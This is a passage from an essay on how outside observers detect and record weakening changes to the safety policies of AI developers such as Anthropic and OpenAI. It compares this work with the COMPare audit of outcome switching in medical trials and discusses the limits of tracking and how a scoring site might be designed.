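| Anthropic: broader competitor clause | 15 Oct 2024 | Stein-Perlman | Same day | An employee replied, but on other points |
| Anthropic: promise to define the next safety level | 15 Oct 2024 | Obsolete | 219 days | Called the 2023 policy outdated |
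| OpenAI: tests of fine-tuned models | 15 Apr 2025 | Steven Adler | A day at most | None found |
| Anthropic: more insiders excluded | 14 May 2025 | Ryan Greenblatt | Nine days | Had already given reasons, but didn't explain the timing |
| Anthropic: unclear research threshold | 24 Feb 2026 | Readers of the policy | 37 days at most | Reworded it |

The delay in the second row was long partly because Anthropic removed the promise in a rewrite without replacing it. Readers comparing two passages will spot new wording, but they can easily overlook a sentence that has no counterpart in the new text. Stein-Perlman compared the versions on the day of the rewrite and didn't mention the missing promise. Anthropic acknowledged the change in a changelog 52 days before Obsolete reported it.

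Even the short delays were too long to affect a release. Greenblatt published his criticism the day after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI released o3 the day after it changed its framework. The last row shows a better outcome, in which Anthropic changed unclear wording and credited readers with noticing it. But a request for clarity was easier for the company to accept than an accusation that it had broken a promise.

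The table can't include weakening changes that nobody has found yet, so it makes detection look faster than it is.

Some promises lapse without anyone editing them. In 2023, Anthropic said it would publish a fuller list of its ASL-3 security measures once RAND released a report on protecting model weights. RAND released it in late May 2024, but in October a commenter on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* pointed out that Anthropic had never published the list.

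Outsiders also make mistakes. Stein-Perlman had accused Anthropic of treating its ASL-3 threshold for autonomy as only a warning line when it tested Claude 3 Opus. An Anthropic employee disagreed, and another reader checked the 2023 text and found that the threshold applied to a general kind of task, not to the five sample tasks Anthropic had used. The company therefore hadn't clearly changed its policy, though it might still have chosen a poor warning test. Stein-Perlman withdrew the accusation, left it visible in a footnote, and corrected it wherever else he had made it. The correction took an informed critic, a patient employee and a third person willing to check the text, and most disputes over a policy won't have all three.

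### What happened when researchers tracked changes in medical trials

Medicine has a longer history of outsiders checking whether people kept to what they had announced. Before a clinical trial starts, researchers are supposed to name the outcomes they will measure, such as deaths within a year. If they choose the outcomes after seeing the results, they can pick the ones that flatter the treatment. Suppose a treatment does nothing and the researchers measure 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking like a real effect. The chance that at least one does is

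1 − 0.95²⁰

or about 64%. CONSORT, the main reporting standard, lets researchers change their outcomes as long as they declare the change and explain it. This is much the same as what a changelog asks of an AI developer.

For six weeks, Ben Goldacre and colleagues at the University of Oxford checked every trial in five leading medical journals against the plans its researchers had registered or published. They published the results of this project, called COMPare, in the journal *Trials* in 2019. Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies that called for a correction. On average, a trial correctly reported 76% of its planned primary outcomes and 55% of its secondary ones, and added about five new outcomes without declaring them.

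The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, after a median delay of 99 days. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none, although all five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* published letters but warned readers not to treat the project's assessments as an accurate guide to a trial's quality.

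In a companion paper, the team analysed how the trials' researchers replied. Many defended practices that CONSORT rules out, such as choosing outcomes after a trial began. Some argued that readers should simply trust them, and some attacked the critics personally.

COMPare gives little reason to expect that exposure alone will get people to correct the record. It can't show whether tracking changes later behaviour, because the team had no comparison group and didn't measure whether the same journals improved. Researchers who received a letter may have been more careful the next time, whatever they wrote in reply.

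Unlike the COMPare team, people who track AI policies don't need an editor's permission to publish. But the COMPare team could point to a standard that the journals had already endorsed, while AI developers have no common rule on which changes they must declare. A developer can therefore answer a critic by saying it never promised to list every change.

### What outsiders can't see

A tracker can compare only what a developer publishes. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful, and that it can't assess practices such as spending on the security of model weights. Outsiders usually learn that a company has reinterpreted a commitment only when a release reveals it. For example, Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model. That decision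 depended on what "frontier" meant, and OpenAI could make it without editing anything.

Researchers can sometimes detect an unpublished rule from how a model behaves. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) repeatedly tested whether models from OpenAI and DeepSeek would refuse to write about each of more than 400 topics. They found evidence that such tests can reveal policy changes a company hasn't announced. The method might also show that a developer had loosened its safeguards against misuse. But it can't show that a developer had weakened a commitment to pause, because a decision to keep training doesn't show in a model's answers.

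Tracking also depends on very few people. When Stein-Perlman stopped updating AI Lab Watch, nobody took over. The Future of Life Institute used his list of companies' safety research for its index and had to add everything published since his last update. Greenblatt wrote that he had never made some of his concerns about AI companies public because criticism like his took so much time. In the 2024 discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a METR employee said METR couldn't promise thorough evaluations for every leading company at short notice, but considered companies' reluctance to share access a bigger obstacle.

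### Does tracking punish the companies that promise most?

After Obsolete's article appeared, a forum user proposed a website that would shame companies for going back on their safety commitments. Stein-Perlman objected that the site would discourage companies from making commitments that anyone could check. He added that companies that make real commitments and break some tend to be better than companies that never make any.

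If a site counted only breaches, a company that made ten promises and broke two would look worse than one that made none. The first company could also keep a clean record by withdrawing the two promises just before it would have broken them, so the site would reward the weakening changes it was meant to prevent.

The user then suggested a table with a row for each thing a company should do. Three colours would show whether a company hadn't promised it, had promised it, or was doing it. A company that made a promise would then look better than one that made none. The table would also need a fourth colour for promises that a company had withdrawn, with the date and the reason, so that withdrawing a promise didn't look the same as never having made it.

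Stein-Perlman thought the table was an improvement, but replied that nearly all the commitments were too vague to score and that companies could easily make promises about the future. He worried less about clear breaches than about companies that complied with weak policies and were still unsafe. Trackers therefore have good reason to look at what companies do as well as what they promise. But if nobody recorded the old promises, a company with a weak policy could claim that it had never had a stronger one.
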